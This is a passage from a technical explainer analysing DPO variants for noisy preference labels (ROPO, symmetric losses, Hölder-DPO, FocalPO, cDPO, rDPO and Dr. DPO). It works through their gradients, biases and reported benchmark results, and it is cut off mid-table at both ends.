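3. It computes the loss of each candidate and adds the one with the lowest loss to the training data.

This requires no reward model or other outside judge, but it assumes that the original responses are better than the model's own, which becomes less plausible as the model improves. The replacement also keeps the prompt but not the preference. If ROPO discarded the hot-pot pair, the candidate with the lowest loss would probably have the response with headings as its chosen response, so the screen-reader user's choice would be lost.

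### ROPO's pull

ROPO trains and filters with a loss proportional to

−log p + α(1 − p),

where the developer sets α to 1 or more. The slope of the first term with respect to the margin is −(1 − p), and the slope of 1 − p is −p(1 − p). The pull is therefore proportional to

(1 − p)(1 + αp).

Its derivative with respect to p is α − 1 − 2αp, which is zero at p = (α − 1)/(2α). For any α above 1, the pull peaks at that point and falls for worse fits. Liang and colleagues mostly use α = 14, which puts the peak at p = 0.46. The maximum pull is (1 + α)²/(4α), or about 4 for α = 14, and the pull falls to 1 as p approaches 0, so the worst-fitted pairs still get about a quarter of the maximum.

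In Example A, the pair at p = 0.1 supplies 29% of the total pull, compared with 60% in DPO. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, ROPO's loss would cut the flipped pairs' share of the pull from 20% to 9%, even without the filter. It would cut the share of the clean but badly fitted pairs in the tail proportionally more, from 35% to 12%, because the model fits some of the flipped pairs well.

Liang and colleagues keep the −log p term because it leads to less extreme probabilities, which they think could help avoid discrimination against minorities, and because its greater weight on badly fitted examples may be useful when the labels are clean.

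### ROPO's results

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two models from 2023. They trained on UltraFeedback, on Alpaca Comparison, whose labels come from GPT-4's scores, and on TL;DR, after flipping 0, 20 or 40% of the labels at random. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, or, for TL;DR, with the summaries labeled as chosen. Win rates, in percent, were:

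| Model and data | DPO, 0% | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | ROPO, 0% | ROPO, 20% | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
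| Llama, TL;DR | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

When 40% of the labels were flipped, DPO's scores fell by between 4 and 22 points and ROPO's by at most 3.4. ROPO also beat three other baselines in all 18 settings. Liang and colleagues chose α and d on data without injected flips and left them unchanged, so ROPO wasn't tuned to the flip rate.

Even with no labels flipped, ROPO's lead on TL;DR is 16 points for Mistral and 22 for Llama. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original data are noisy. Rejection sampling could also explain the lead, because it adds pairs in which the dataset's summaries beat the model's own, and GPT-4 graded the models against summaries from the same dataset.

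They added the components one at a time only for Mistral on UltraFeedback:

| Method | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filter and rejection sampling | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

At 40% flips, the loss added 3.7 points and the filter added 1.7, although the paper calls the filter the most effective component. Without flips, the loss lowered the score by 1.4 points, and rejection sampling made up for the drop. These differences are small for a test with 805 prompts, where chance alone moves a win rate near 90% by about a point. Also, the DPO score of 90.6 is the published result of an existing model, Zephyr-7B-β, not a run from the same experiment.

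Random flips are a convenient test because they affect easy and hard comparisons equally, but real mistakes seldom do. In the ICML 2025 version, Liang and colleagues added four noise settings that they describe as practical, and ROPO beat all the baselines in those too.

### Why some losses tolerate flips

The second term in ROPO's loss, 1 − p, has a property that researchers studied in classification well before DPO. A loss ℓ(m) is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K for every margin. For 1 − p the constant is 1, because reversing a label changes its fit from p to 1 − p. If random flips reverse each label with probability ε, the expected loss on a pair whose correct label has margin m is

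(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)
= (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε (K − ℓ(m))
= (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK.

Suppose a loss's values at margins m and −m always sum to the same constant, and a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random. Averaged over all pairs, the noisy loss is then the clean loss times 1 − 2ε, plus a constant, so the same parameters minimize both for any ε below one half. This holds for any model, including one too small to fit every comparison. It fails for DPO because the sum −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) grows with the size of the margin, from 1.39 at m = 0 to 2.41 at m = 2.2. Flipped labels therefore penalize large margins and push the model toward indifference between the two responses.

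Differentiating the symmetry condition gives ℓ′(m) = ℓ′(−m), so a pair at fit p has the same pull as one at 1 − p. Two opposite labels on the same comparison therefore cancel exactly, whatever the model's current margin, and the majority label determines the direction of the update. A symmetric loss doesn't have to pull less on pairs as their fit worsens. For example, the loss 1 − m is symmetric and pulls equally on every pair.

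Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply symmetric losses to preference training and argue that the result extends to one-sided errors. The order of the two responses in a pair is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses the label. Suppose the better response comes first in 80% of pairs, and annotators mislabel half of the pairs where it comes second but none of the others. Then 10% of all labels are flipped, and Nishimori and colleagues treat these errors as equivalent to random flips at that rate.

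That equivalence requires a response's position to be unrelated to its content. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always picks GPT-4's output over an older model's. This annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-4's output is worse, a flip rate of 100% on those pairs, and their theorem requires a rate below 50%. Even below 50%, flip rates that differ between pairs can move the minimum, because the noisy loss weights each pair's clean loss by 1 − 2ε_i, where ε_i is that pair's flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably more common when two responses are similar.

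The theorem also assumes unlimited data. At a flip rate of 40%, the factor 1 − 2ε is 0.2, so the useful part of the loss shrinks to a fifth, and it takes roughly 25 times as many pairs to distinguish it from chance variation as clearly as with no flips. In a small test, Nishimori and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to pick the larger digit. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 40%, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% with DPO's loss. With the symmetric loss, 1 − p, it fell less, but still substantially, from 91.2% to 68.8%.

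They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on 20,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. To compare losses directly, they used ROPO's loss without its filter or rejection sampling. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers against reference responses, with these win rates in percent:

| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
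| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| 1 − p | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

ROPO's loss beat DPO in every setting, but flipped labels lowered its scores about as much, by 5.1 and 4.5 points compared with 4.9 and 4.8 for DPO, so its advantage here is a general improvement rather than tolerance of noise. Scores with the fully symmetric loss fell by only 3.7 and 2.6 points. In its published version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its results more cautiously, as competitive with or better than existing robust methods when noise is high.

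### What happens to close calls

Symmetric losses keep the order of two responses but lose the strength of the preference. Suppose a share P of labels favors A, and the model gives A the probability a. The expected value of 1 − p is

P(1 − a) + (1 − P)a = P − (2P − 1)a.

This is a straight line in a. If P is above one half, it is lowest at a = 1, whether P is 0.51 or 0.99. The following table shows where training would settle if the model could fit each comparison separately, including the worst-case weighting discussed earlier:

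| Labels for A | Worst-case, τ = 1 | DPO | ROPO's loss, α = 14 | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 82% | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |

Worst-case weighting moves every comparison toward an even split, whereas ROPO moves it toward certainty. The flips barely change ROPO's result on Example B, which is 0.99 with the true 90:10 split and 0.98 with the recorded 82:18 split. Both are well above 0.9, the share of people who actually prefer A. On the bean recipes, where p should settle near 0.5, ROPO would turn a slight majority for one of them into a strong preference.

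Nishimori and colleagues argue that it is enough for rewards to be in the correct order. They prove that a model trained on such rewards earns a higher expected reward than its reference model. That is a low bar, because the increase could be very small. DPO-style training trades reward against drift from the reference, and a model that treats slight and strong preferences alike will drift as far for a trivial improvement as for an important one.

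### Hölder-DPO

ROPO's pull on a flipped label never reaches zero. Robust statistics has a stricter standard, based on the influence function, which measures how far the trained parameters move when a tiny share of bad data enters the training set. An estimator is redescending if this influence returns to zero as the bad data become more extreme. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies this standard to flipped preference pairs. In DPO, a flipped pair's influence is proportional to its gradient. The pair's pull approaches 1 as p approaches 0, so its influence levels off without returning to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that four DPO variants, including Dr. DPO, aren't redescending either.

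Their own method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a flipped pair's influence by p^γ, where γ is a positive number that the developer sets. Since p^γ goes to zero with p, a sufficiently extreme flip has almost no effect. In practice, the method minimizes the average of

−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ),

whose pull is proportional to p^γ(1 − p)². One factor of 1 − p more than in the theorem appears because training estimates the second term from the labeled pairs, while in theory that term depends only on the model. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is coarse.

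The main Hölder-DPO experiments use γ = 2, which makes the loss −3p² + 2p³. Its values at p and 1 − p always sum to −1, so this loss is symmetric. The three-line proof therefore applies to it, and it also loses information about preference strength. The simpler loss 1 − p, whose pull is p(1 − p), also has an influence that returns to zero.

The theory behind Hölder-DPO assumes that a model trained on clean data would give flipped labels almost no probability. That is reasonable when one response is plainly better, but if people split 60:40 on a comparison, a model that matches them gives the flipped majority label a fit of 0.4. The pull also vanishes for any pair the model strongly rejects, whatever the reason. With γ = 2, a pair whose fit falls from 0.5 to 0.1 loses 87% of its pull, while in DPO its pull nearly doubles. If the model failed to learn a rare preference early, the pairs that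 express it would have little chance to correct the model later.

The experiments mostly meet the assumption. In the first, GPT-2-large wrote continuations of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labeled the pairs. Training used 10,000 pairs that were not close calls, with 10 to 40% of the labels flipped. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose. Raising γ from 1 to 6 increased the reward at 40% flips from 0.90 to 0.96.

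In the second, Fujisawa and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2 on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses. Hölder-DPO again did best, and Phi-2's answers slightly outperformed GPT-4's, with GPT-4 as the judge. Flipped labels are probably easy to resist in these data because a model can learn to recognize GPT-4's writing. On OASST1, a set of multilingual conversations, with 40% of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO reached a win rate of 63% with Ministral-8B, compared with 58% for DPO, and 65% with NeMo-12B, compared with 60% for DPO.

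Hölder-DPO lost its advantage once the suspect labels were removed. Fujisawa and colleagues used it to find likely wrong labels in the original HH-RLHF, then removed them. Plain DPO on the remaining pairs did better than Hölder-DPO on the full dataset. They expected this, because a loss that gives badly fitted pairs less weight discards useful information when the labels are right.

### FocalPO

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of badly fitted pairs for a different reason. It cites a 2024 finding that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly at the start, even though it gives them the most weight. If so, the extra weight is wasted even when the labels are correct, and training might work better if it reinforced pairs the model can already rank correctly.

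The method adapts focal loss, which computer vision researchers use to concentrate training on hard examples by multiplying the loss by (1 − p)^γ. FocalPO reverses the emphasis with the loss −p^γ log p, whose pull is

p^γ(1 − p)(1 + γ log p).

Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.05, which makes the change small. In Example A, the pairs' shares of the total pull compare as follows:

| Method | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
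|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 8% | 37% | 56% |
| ROPO's loss, α = 14 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| 1 − p | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 10% | 79% | 10% |

Liu and colleagues say FocalPO gives the highest weight to pairs with margins near zero. But by their formula, the pull at γ = 0.05 peaks at a margin of roughly −2.2, where the fit is about 0.1. FocalPO therefore still pulls harder on moderately misranked pairs than on correctly ranked ones, and it differs clearly from DPO only on pairs with much worse fits.

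Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses ranked by ArmoRM, without flipping any labels. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7% with FocalPO for Llama, and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the gains were 1.5 and 0.7 points. The 6.5-point gain for Llama is surprisingly large for such a slight change in weighting. Part of that gain could come from tuning, since they searched over learning rates for each method on Llama and reported the best result.

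They also tried the opposite, using the original focal factor with γ = 1 to give misranked pairs more weight, and the resulting model did worse than DPO. This is direct evidence against giving badly fitted pairs more weight when nobody has deliberately added label noise, but the two variants differ in strength as well as direction. In Example A, the variant that adds weight raises the worst pair's share of the pull from 60% to 70%, while FocalPO lowers it only to 56%. AI judges produced all the labels, so some of the misranked pairs may be the judges' mistakes.

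## Correcting for wrong labels without judging each pair

In Example B, 90% of people prefer response A, but random flips leave only 82% of the recorded labels in its favor. A developer who knows the flip rate can calculate the original 90% from the 82% without finding out which labels are wrong.

Two variants of DPO use an overall flip rate without trying to find the wrong labels. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 technical note, and Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024. PyTorch's code for the DPO loss includes Mitchell's formula, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a popular training tool, lists rDPO as the "robust" loss.

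### The two losses

cDPO applies label smoothing, a technique from classification that makes the training target slightly less than certain. Instead of a target probability of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, it uses 1 − ε and ε. The loss is

−(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p).

rDPO reverses the sign of the second term and rescales the result:

[−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε).

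Both reduce to DPO when ε is zero. Because log(1 − p) = log p − m, they also have a simpler form:

cDPO: −log p + εm

rDPO: −log p − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] m

So cDPO penalizes large margins and rDPO favors them. Although both are meant for noisy labels, they change DPO in opposite directions.

### Why rDPO's loss is unbiased

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's expected loss on a noisy label equals DPO's loss on the label before any flip. Let m be the margin in favor of the annotator's original choice, and let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). A flip reverses the margin, so it swaps ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m) in the loss. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

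{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m)]} / (1 − 2ε)
= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(m) / (1 − 2ε)
= ℓ(m).

The terms in ℓ(−m) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε.

For example, suppose the model gives the original label a probability of 0.9, and ε is 0.1. DPO's loss is 0.105 if the label is unchanged and 2.303 if it is flipped, which averages 0.325, about three times the clean loss. rDPO's loss is −0.169 in the first case and 2.577 in the second, which averages 0.105, the same as the clean loss.

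The proof doesn't depend on the form of ℓ, so the same correction works for other losses. Chowdhury and colleagues extend it to reward models and to two alternatives to DPO, SLiC and IPO. For a symmetric loss such as 1 − p, the correction only rescales the loss and adds a constant. Symmetric losses therefore need no estimate of ε, but unlike rDPO, they don't preserve the strength of each preference.

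For cDPO, the same calculation gives an expected loss of

[(1 − ε)² + ε²] ℓ(m) + 2ε(1 − ε) ℓ(−m).

With ε = 0.1, the two weights are 0.82 and 0.18, the same as in DPO with 18% of the labels flipped. So on average, smoothing labels that already contain 10% flips has the same effect as flipping another 10% at random and running plain DPO.

### Neither method discounts badly fitted pairs

The introduction to the rDPO paper says that its gradient weights are "tuned to the noise level" and so mitigate the effect of noisy preferences. A reader could easily conclude that rDPO pulls less on the pairs most likely to have wrong labels. But the formulas that Chowdhury and colleagues derive later in the paper rule this out. In the terms used here, the pulls are

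DPO: 1 − p

cDPO: (1 − p) − ε

rDPO: (1 − p) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

Each correction changes every pair's pull by the same amount, whatever its fit. In Example A, with ε = 0.1, the results are:

| Method | Pull at p = 0.9 | Pull at p = 0.5 | Pull at p = 0.1 | Worst pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 60% |
| cDPO | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 67% |
| rDPO | 0.225 | 0.625 | 1.025 | 55% |

rDPO lowers the ratio between the worst-fitted and best-fitted pairs' pulls from 9 to about 4.6, but it does so by pulling harder on all three. cDPO raises the ratio without limit, because the best-fitted pair's pull falls to zero. Above p = 0.9 the pull would be negative, and training would push the fit back down.

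In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, the flipped pairs supply 20% of the pull in DPO, 17% in rDPO and 24% in cDPO. But their total pull is 18% larger in rDPO than in DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that on a flipped pair, rDPO's updates are "more aggressive in the wrong direction" than those of DPO or cDPO.

rDPO still helps because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. In Example B, the 82 labels for response A and the 18 for response B each gain an extra pull of 0.125, and the difference adds 8 units of pull toward A. This balances the opposing pulls at the true probability of 0.90, where each side pulls with a total of 18.45. DPO settles at 0.82 and cDPO at about 0.76. Label smoothing limits the model's confidence, but it doesn't undo the flips, and here it moves the model further from what people prefer.

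The result for rDPO relies on having many labels for each comparison, or on similar comparisons sharing parameters so that their labels can correct one another. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair. If a model is flexible enough to memorize a single flipped pair, DPO's pull on that pair fades as the model fits the wrong label, but rDPO's pull never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 40%, this minimum is 2, twice DPO's largest possible pull. cDPO stops at p = 1 − ε, so it is safer against memorization.

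Label smoothing is also useful when several people have judged the same pair. If four out of five chose A, a developer can set the targets to 0.8 and 0.2, and cDPO will fit that split. Annotators would be divided on the bean recipes, so p would settle near 0.5 for them. In this use ε measures disagreement about one pair, so there is no second round of flips. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) raises a different objection, that cDPO can fit the preference distribution accurately and still leave the model's most likely responses among those with low rewards.

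### The exact likelihood

Chowdhury and colleagues begin with a third loss, the exact likelihood of a noisy label. A label can match the model's preference and survive, or contradict it and get flipped, so the loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

cDPO's loss is an upper bound on this one. Chowdhury and colleagues set the exact likelihood aside because, like cDPO, it is a biased estimate of the clean DPO loss. The bias does no harm in Example B, however. The loss is lowest when the predicted share of labels for A matches the observed 82%, and that happens when the model gives A a probability of 0.90. With enough data and the right flip rate, the exact likelihood and rDPO reach the same answer.

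They treat badly fitted pairs very differently on the way. The exact likelihood has a pull of

(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)p].

At ε = 0.1, a pair's pull under the exact likelihood peaks at p = 0.25 and falls toward zero as p decreases further. A pair at p = 0.01 has a pull of 0.07, compared with 1.12 in rDPO. The exact likelihood applies Bayes' rule to each label, so when the model gives a label a very low probability, a flip becomes the more likely explanation and the pair counts for less. A flip rate for the whole dataset is therefore enough to judge single pairs, if the model's predictions are reliable. rDPO doesn't use those predictions to judge whether a label is wrong, so it doesn't reduce the weight of the hot-pot label just because the model has learned that people like headings.

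### The cost in data

Unbiasedness concerns the average, and rDPO's loss varies more around that average than DPO's does. A flip changes DPO's loss on a pair by m, and rDPO's by m/(1 − 2ε). At a 40% flip rate, the pair with a clean loss of 0.105 has an rDPO loss of −4.29 if its label survives and 6.70 if it doesn't. Chowdhury and colleagues give a variance that stays bounded as ε approaches one half, but it is for the loss before division by 1 − 2ε. After the division, the variance due to flips is

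ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 − 2ε)²,

which grows without limit.

The same factor appears in their error bound. It applies most cleanly to log-linear models, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalizing term. If the model has d parameters and n training pairs, the error in the parameters is at most proportional to

[1/(1 − 2ε)] · √(d/n).

Compared with clean labels, the bound is 1.25 times as large at a 10% flip rate and five times as large at 40%. Keeping the bound at its clean-label value would require 1.6 times as many pairs at 10% and, as with symmetric losses, 25 times as many at 40%.

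The proof assumes that the developer knows ε and that the reference model's responses vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. For neural networks, the bound has a further term that more data doesn't remove. The bound also applies only to rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound for DPO on the same noisy labels, so the theorem doesn't establish that rDPO is better than DPO.

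Luo and colleagues explain why DPO may handle wrong labels better than expected. In a linear model with symmetrically distributed features, randomly flipped labels shrink DPO's estimated parameters but don't change their direction. The direction determines which response ranks higher, so plain DPO still learns the right rankings with enough data.

Their simulations agree. They generated comparisons from a linear model with known parameters, flipped labels at random, and chose each method's ε using clean validation data. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, the angle between the estimated and true parameters was about 22 degrees for both DPO and rDPO. The methods differed in relative error, the distance between the estimated and true parameters divided by the size of the true ones:

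| Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.445 | 0.311 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.612 | 0.303 | 0.289 |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.404 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.667 | 0.634 |

rDPO recovers much of the lost preference strength, while cDPO does worse than DPO at every flip rate. With clean labels rDPO is the worst of the four, because it corrects for flips that never happened.

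If flips only shrink the parameters, a developer could also compensate by lowering β, which lets the model move further from its reference for the same margin. In the symmetric linear model, the right β would reproduce rDPO's result exactly, given enough data. A fair test of rDPO on language models should therefore include DPO runs with several values of β.

### Experiments on language models

Chowdhury and colleagues' first experiment used film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations of each review's opening, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 training steps, the classifier gave these average rewards:

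| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

rDPO had already reached 0.99 after 200 steps, while DPO's reward moved between 0.72 and 0.93 during training.

These conditions suit rDPO almost perfectly. The flips are uniform, and before flipping, the response with the higher score is always labeled as preferred, so its true probability of being preferred is 1. With 40% flips, DPO would settle at a probability of 0.60. cDPO, given the true flip rate, would settle at 0.52, so it would barely distinguish a good review from a bad one. The test also doesn't penalize overconfidence, because a model that always writes glowing reviews gets close to the maximum reward.

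Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison with reward models, which they trained on the noisy labels and then used for reinforcement learning. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with cDPO's loss and 0.94 with rDPO's. Label smoothing, which cDPO uses, helped here, although the researchers describe the results as similar to those for DPO.

For the second experiment they used HH-RLHF without adding flips. They tried flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40% in rDPO and found that 10% worked best. The trained models answered prompts from the test set, and an AI judge compared the answers with the responses labeled as chosen. The table shows how much each method improved the win rate over the starting model's, in percent:

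| Model and judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large, judged by Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

rDPO's lead is modest, and part of it may come from tuning, since cDPO used the flip rate that had worked best for rDPO. The result also doesn't show that 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. A higher ε makes rDPO pull harder on well-fitted pairs, which could improve a model for reasons unrelated to flips.

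Luo and colleagues ran a newer test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024. They flipped 10, 20 or 30% of the labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. A reward model compared each method's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. The average win rates were 45.3% for rDPO, 40.7% for DPO and 36.8% for cDPO. rDPO recovered most of the win rate that DPO lost to flipped labels when 10% were flipped (49.4% against DPO's 45.9%), but only about a third of it when 30% were flipped (40.0% against 34.5%).

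These gains don't come from better rankings. On clean held-out pairs, rDPO agreed with 64.6% of the labels and DPO with 65.2%. The gains appeared only in the second pass over the data. After one pass, the two methods' win rates were 30.4% and 30.0%. Longer training alone raised the win rate of DPO on clean labels from 37.8% to 50.0%, so moving further from the reference model evidently helped in this setting. rDPO encourages that movement at any flip rate. Luo and colleagues used the same β throughout, so DPO with a lower β might have matched rDPO, but they didn't test this.

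### When the flip rate is unknown

Both methods need a value for ε. For cDPO, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a default of zero, which is plain DPO. For rDPO, Hugging Face lists a permitted range, from zero up to but not including 0.5, and doesn't recommend a value. In Example B, where the true probability is 0.90 and the true flip rate is 10%, the assumed rate matters a great deal:

| Assumed ε | cDPO settles at | rDPO settles at |
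|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1 |

It is safer to assume too low a flip rate than too high a one, because rDPO then corrects for only some of the flips but still improves on DPO. Too high a rate makes rDPO exaggerate the preference, and at assumed rates of 0.18 or more the margin grows without limit.

The recorded labels alone don't determine the flip rate. A split of 82 to 18 could come from a true split of 82:18 with no flips, 90:10 with 10% flips, or unanimous agreement with 18% flips. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which compares models on data held out from training. But if the held-out labels contain the same flips, the DPO loss on them is lowest at 0.82, so choosing the lowest loss would mean making no correction. Accuracy, which they used on HH-RLHF, doesn't help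 in this example either, because A ranks first at every value in the table. It can help choose between models that rank some pairs differently, but the ε selected this way may not be the true flip rate.

Developers can also estimate the flip rate by having experts relabel a sample. With 400 pairs and a true flip rate of 10%, chance would usually move the estimate by only one or two percentage points. Experts' disagreement with correct labels is a bigger problem. In Example B, an expert whose preferences match the population's would contradict the recorded label 24% of the time, more than twice the flip rate. Entering 0.24 into rDPO as the flip rate would push the model to certainty.

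Asking annotators about pairs with an undisputed answer avoids this problem, because any other answer is then an error. *RE-PO* instead estimates during training the probability that each label is correct, so it does judge individual pairs.

### When errors are not uniform

Annotators probably make fewer mistakes on easy pairs than on hard ones. If so, a flip rate measured on undisputed pairs is too low for the rest of the data, and no single value of ε is right for every pair.

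Suppose that 90% of people prefer response A in each of two comparisons. The first is easy to read, and none of its labels are flipped. The second involves long technical answers, and 20% of its labels are flipped. The average flip rate is 10%, so a developer sets ε to 0.1. The recorded labels favor A 90% of the time in the first comparison and 74% in the second. DPO would settle at those same probabilities, while rDPO would settle at 100% and 80%. rDPO therefore treats a 90% preference as certain in the first comparison and corrects only part of the labeling error in the second.

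Both methods still rank A first. Uneven flips distort the strength of preferences but not their order, as long as fewer than half of the labels on each comparison are flipped and the model can fit each comparison separately.

Flips can change the order when they depend on a feature that many pairs share. If annotators often mislabel pairs in which the better answer is short, a model will learn to favor length, and rDPO cannot distinguish this pattern from a real preference. Luo and colleagues simulated such errors by making the chance of a flip depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. When that feature had a skewed distribution, both DPO and rDPO estimated parameters about 34 degrees from the true direction. rDPO reduced the relative error from 0.67 to 0.56, but only by correcting the size of the parameters.

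*When Human Preferences Flip* models a separate flip probability for each pair, and Yang and colleagues consider attackers who choose which labels to flip.

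## Dr. DPO and two meanings of "robust"

rDPO works only as well as the developer's estimate of the flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed a method that needs no such estimate. They call it Dr. DPO, for "distributionally robustifying DPO", and describe it as optimizing against worst-case pairs. Xu and colleagues describe KLDPO in much the same terms, so one would expect both methods to give badly fitted pairs extra weight. KLDPO does, but Dr. DPO gives them less weight than plain DPO.

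### The derivation

Both methods consider every distribution Q within a given KL divergence ρ of the observed distribution P. KLDPO looks for the Q with the highest expected loss. Dr. DPO solves

max over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of Σ Q(i) log p_i.

The maximum over the ambiguity set selects the best case, even though it resembles a worst-case problem. The term log p is the log-likelihood of a label, which is the negative of the DPO loss, so the Q that maximizes it is the one with the lowest loss. Training then raises the log-likelihood further, so the choice of Q and the training both lower the loss. In KLDPO, Q is chosen to raise the loss, while training lowers it.

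The solution follows the same steps as for KLDPO, with −ℓ in place of ℓ. The weights are proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), where β′ is a temperature that the developer sets, separate from the β in the margin. Substituting these weights gives the Dr. DPO loss,

−β′ log E[exp(−ℓ/β′)],

where E is the average over the observed pairs. This expression equals the lowest value that E_Q[ℓ] + β′ KL(Q‖P) can take for any Q. It is a soft minimum, which approaches the lowest single loss as β′ goes to zero and the ordinary average as β′ grows. The KL worst-case objective is τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)], a soft maximum.

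The proof in the Dr. DPO paper has a sign error that hides the difference. It adds the divergence penalty to the quantity being maximized instead of subtracting it. Solving the problem as printed would give the worst-case weights, proportional to exp(ℓ/β′), but the next line of the proof has exp(−ℓ/β′), and so does the published code. Yang and colleagues, who implemented Dr. DPO as a baseline, call the objective a soft minimum, not the KL worst-case risk.

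Wu and colleagues similarly interpret DPO itself as a worst-case method for handling a poor reference model. DPO seeks the model with the highest expected reward within some KL divergence of the reference, and they treat this maximization as the adversary's. In an appendix, they remark that the quantity to maximize is "traditionally a loss, but varies in different applications". But the choice matters, because an adversary would look for the lowest reward.

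Their practical advice on this point doesn't depend on the interpretation. They damaged the reference model by training it on rejected responses from HH-RLHF and left the preference pairs unchanged. The more rejected responses they used, the lower the best value of β. A lower β lets the model move further from its reference, which makes sense when the reference is bad.

### The example with two pairs

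Wu and colleagues illustrate Dr. DPO with two pairs, one correctly labeled with a loss of 0.1 and one flipped with a loss of 1.0. They set β′ to 0.1. The table compares their weights with those of the KL worst case at the same temperature, scaled so that equal weighting gives each pair a weight of 1:

| Objective | Weight on loss 0.1 | Weight on loss 1.0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO (best case) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
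| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
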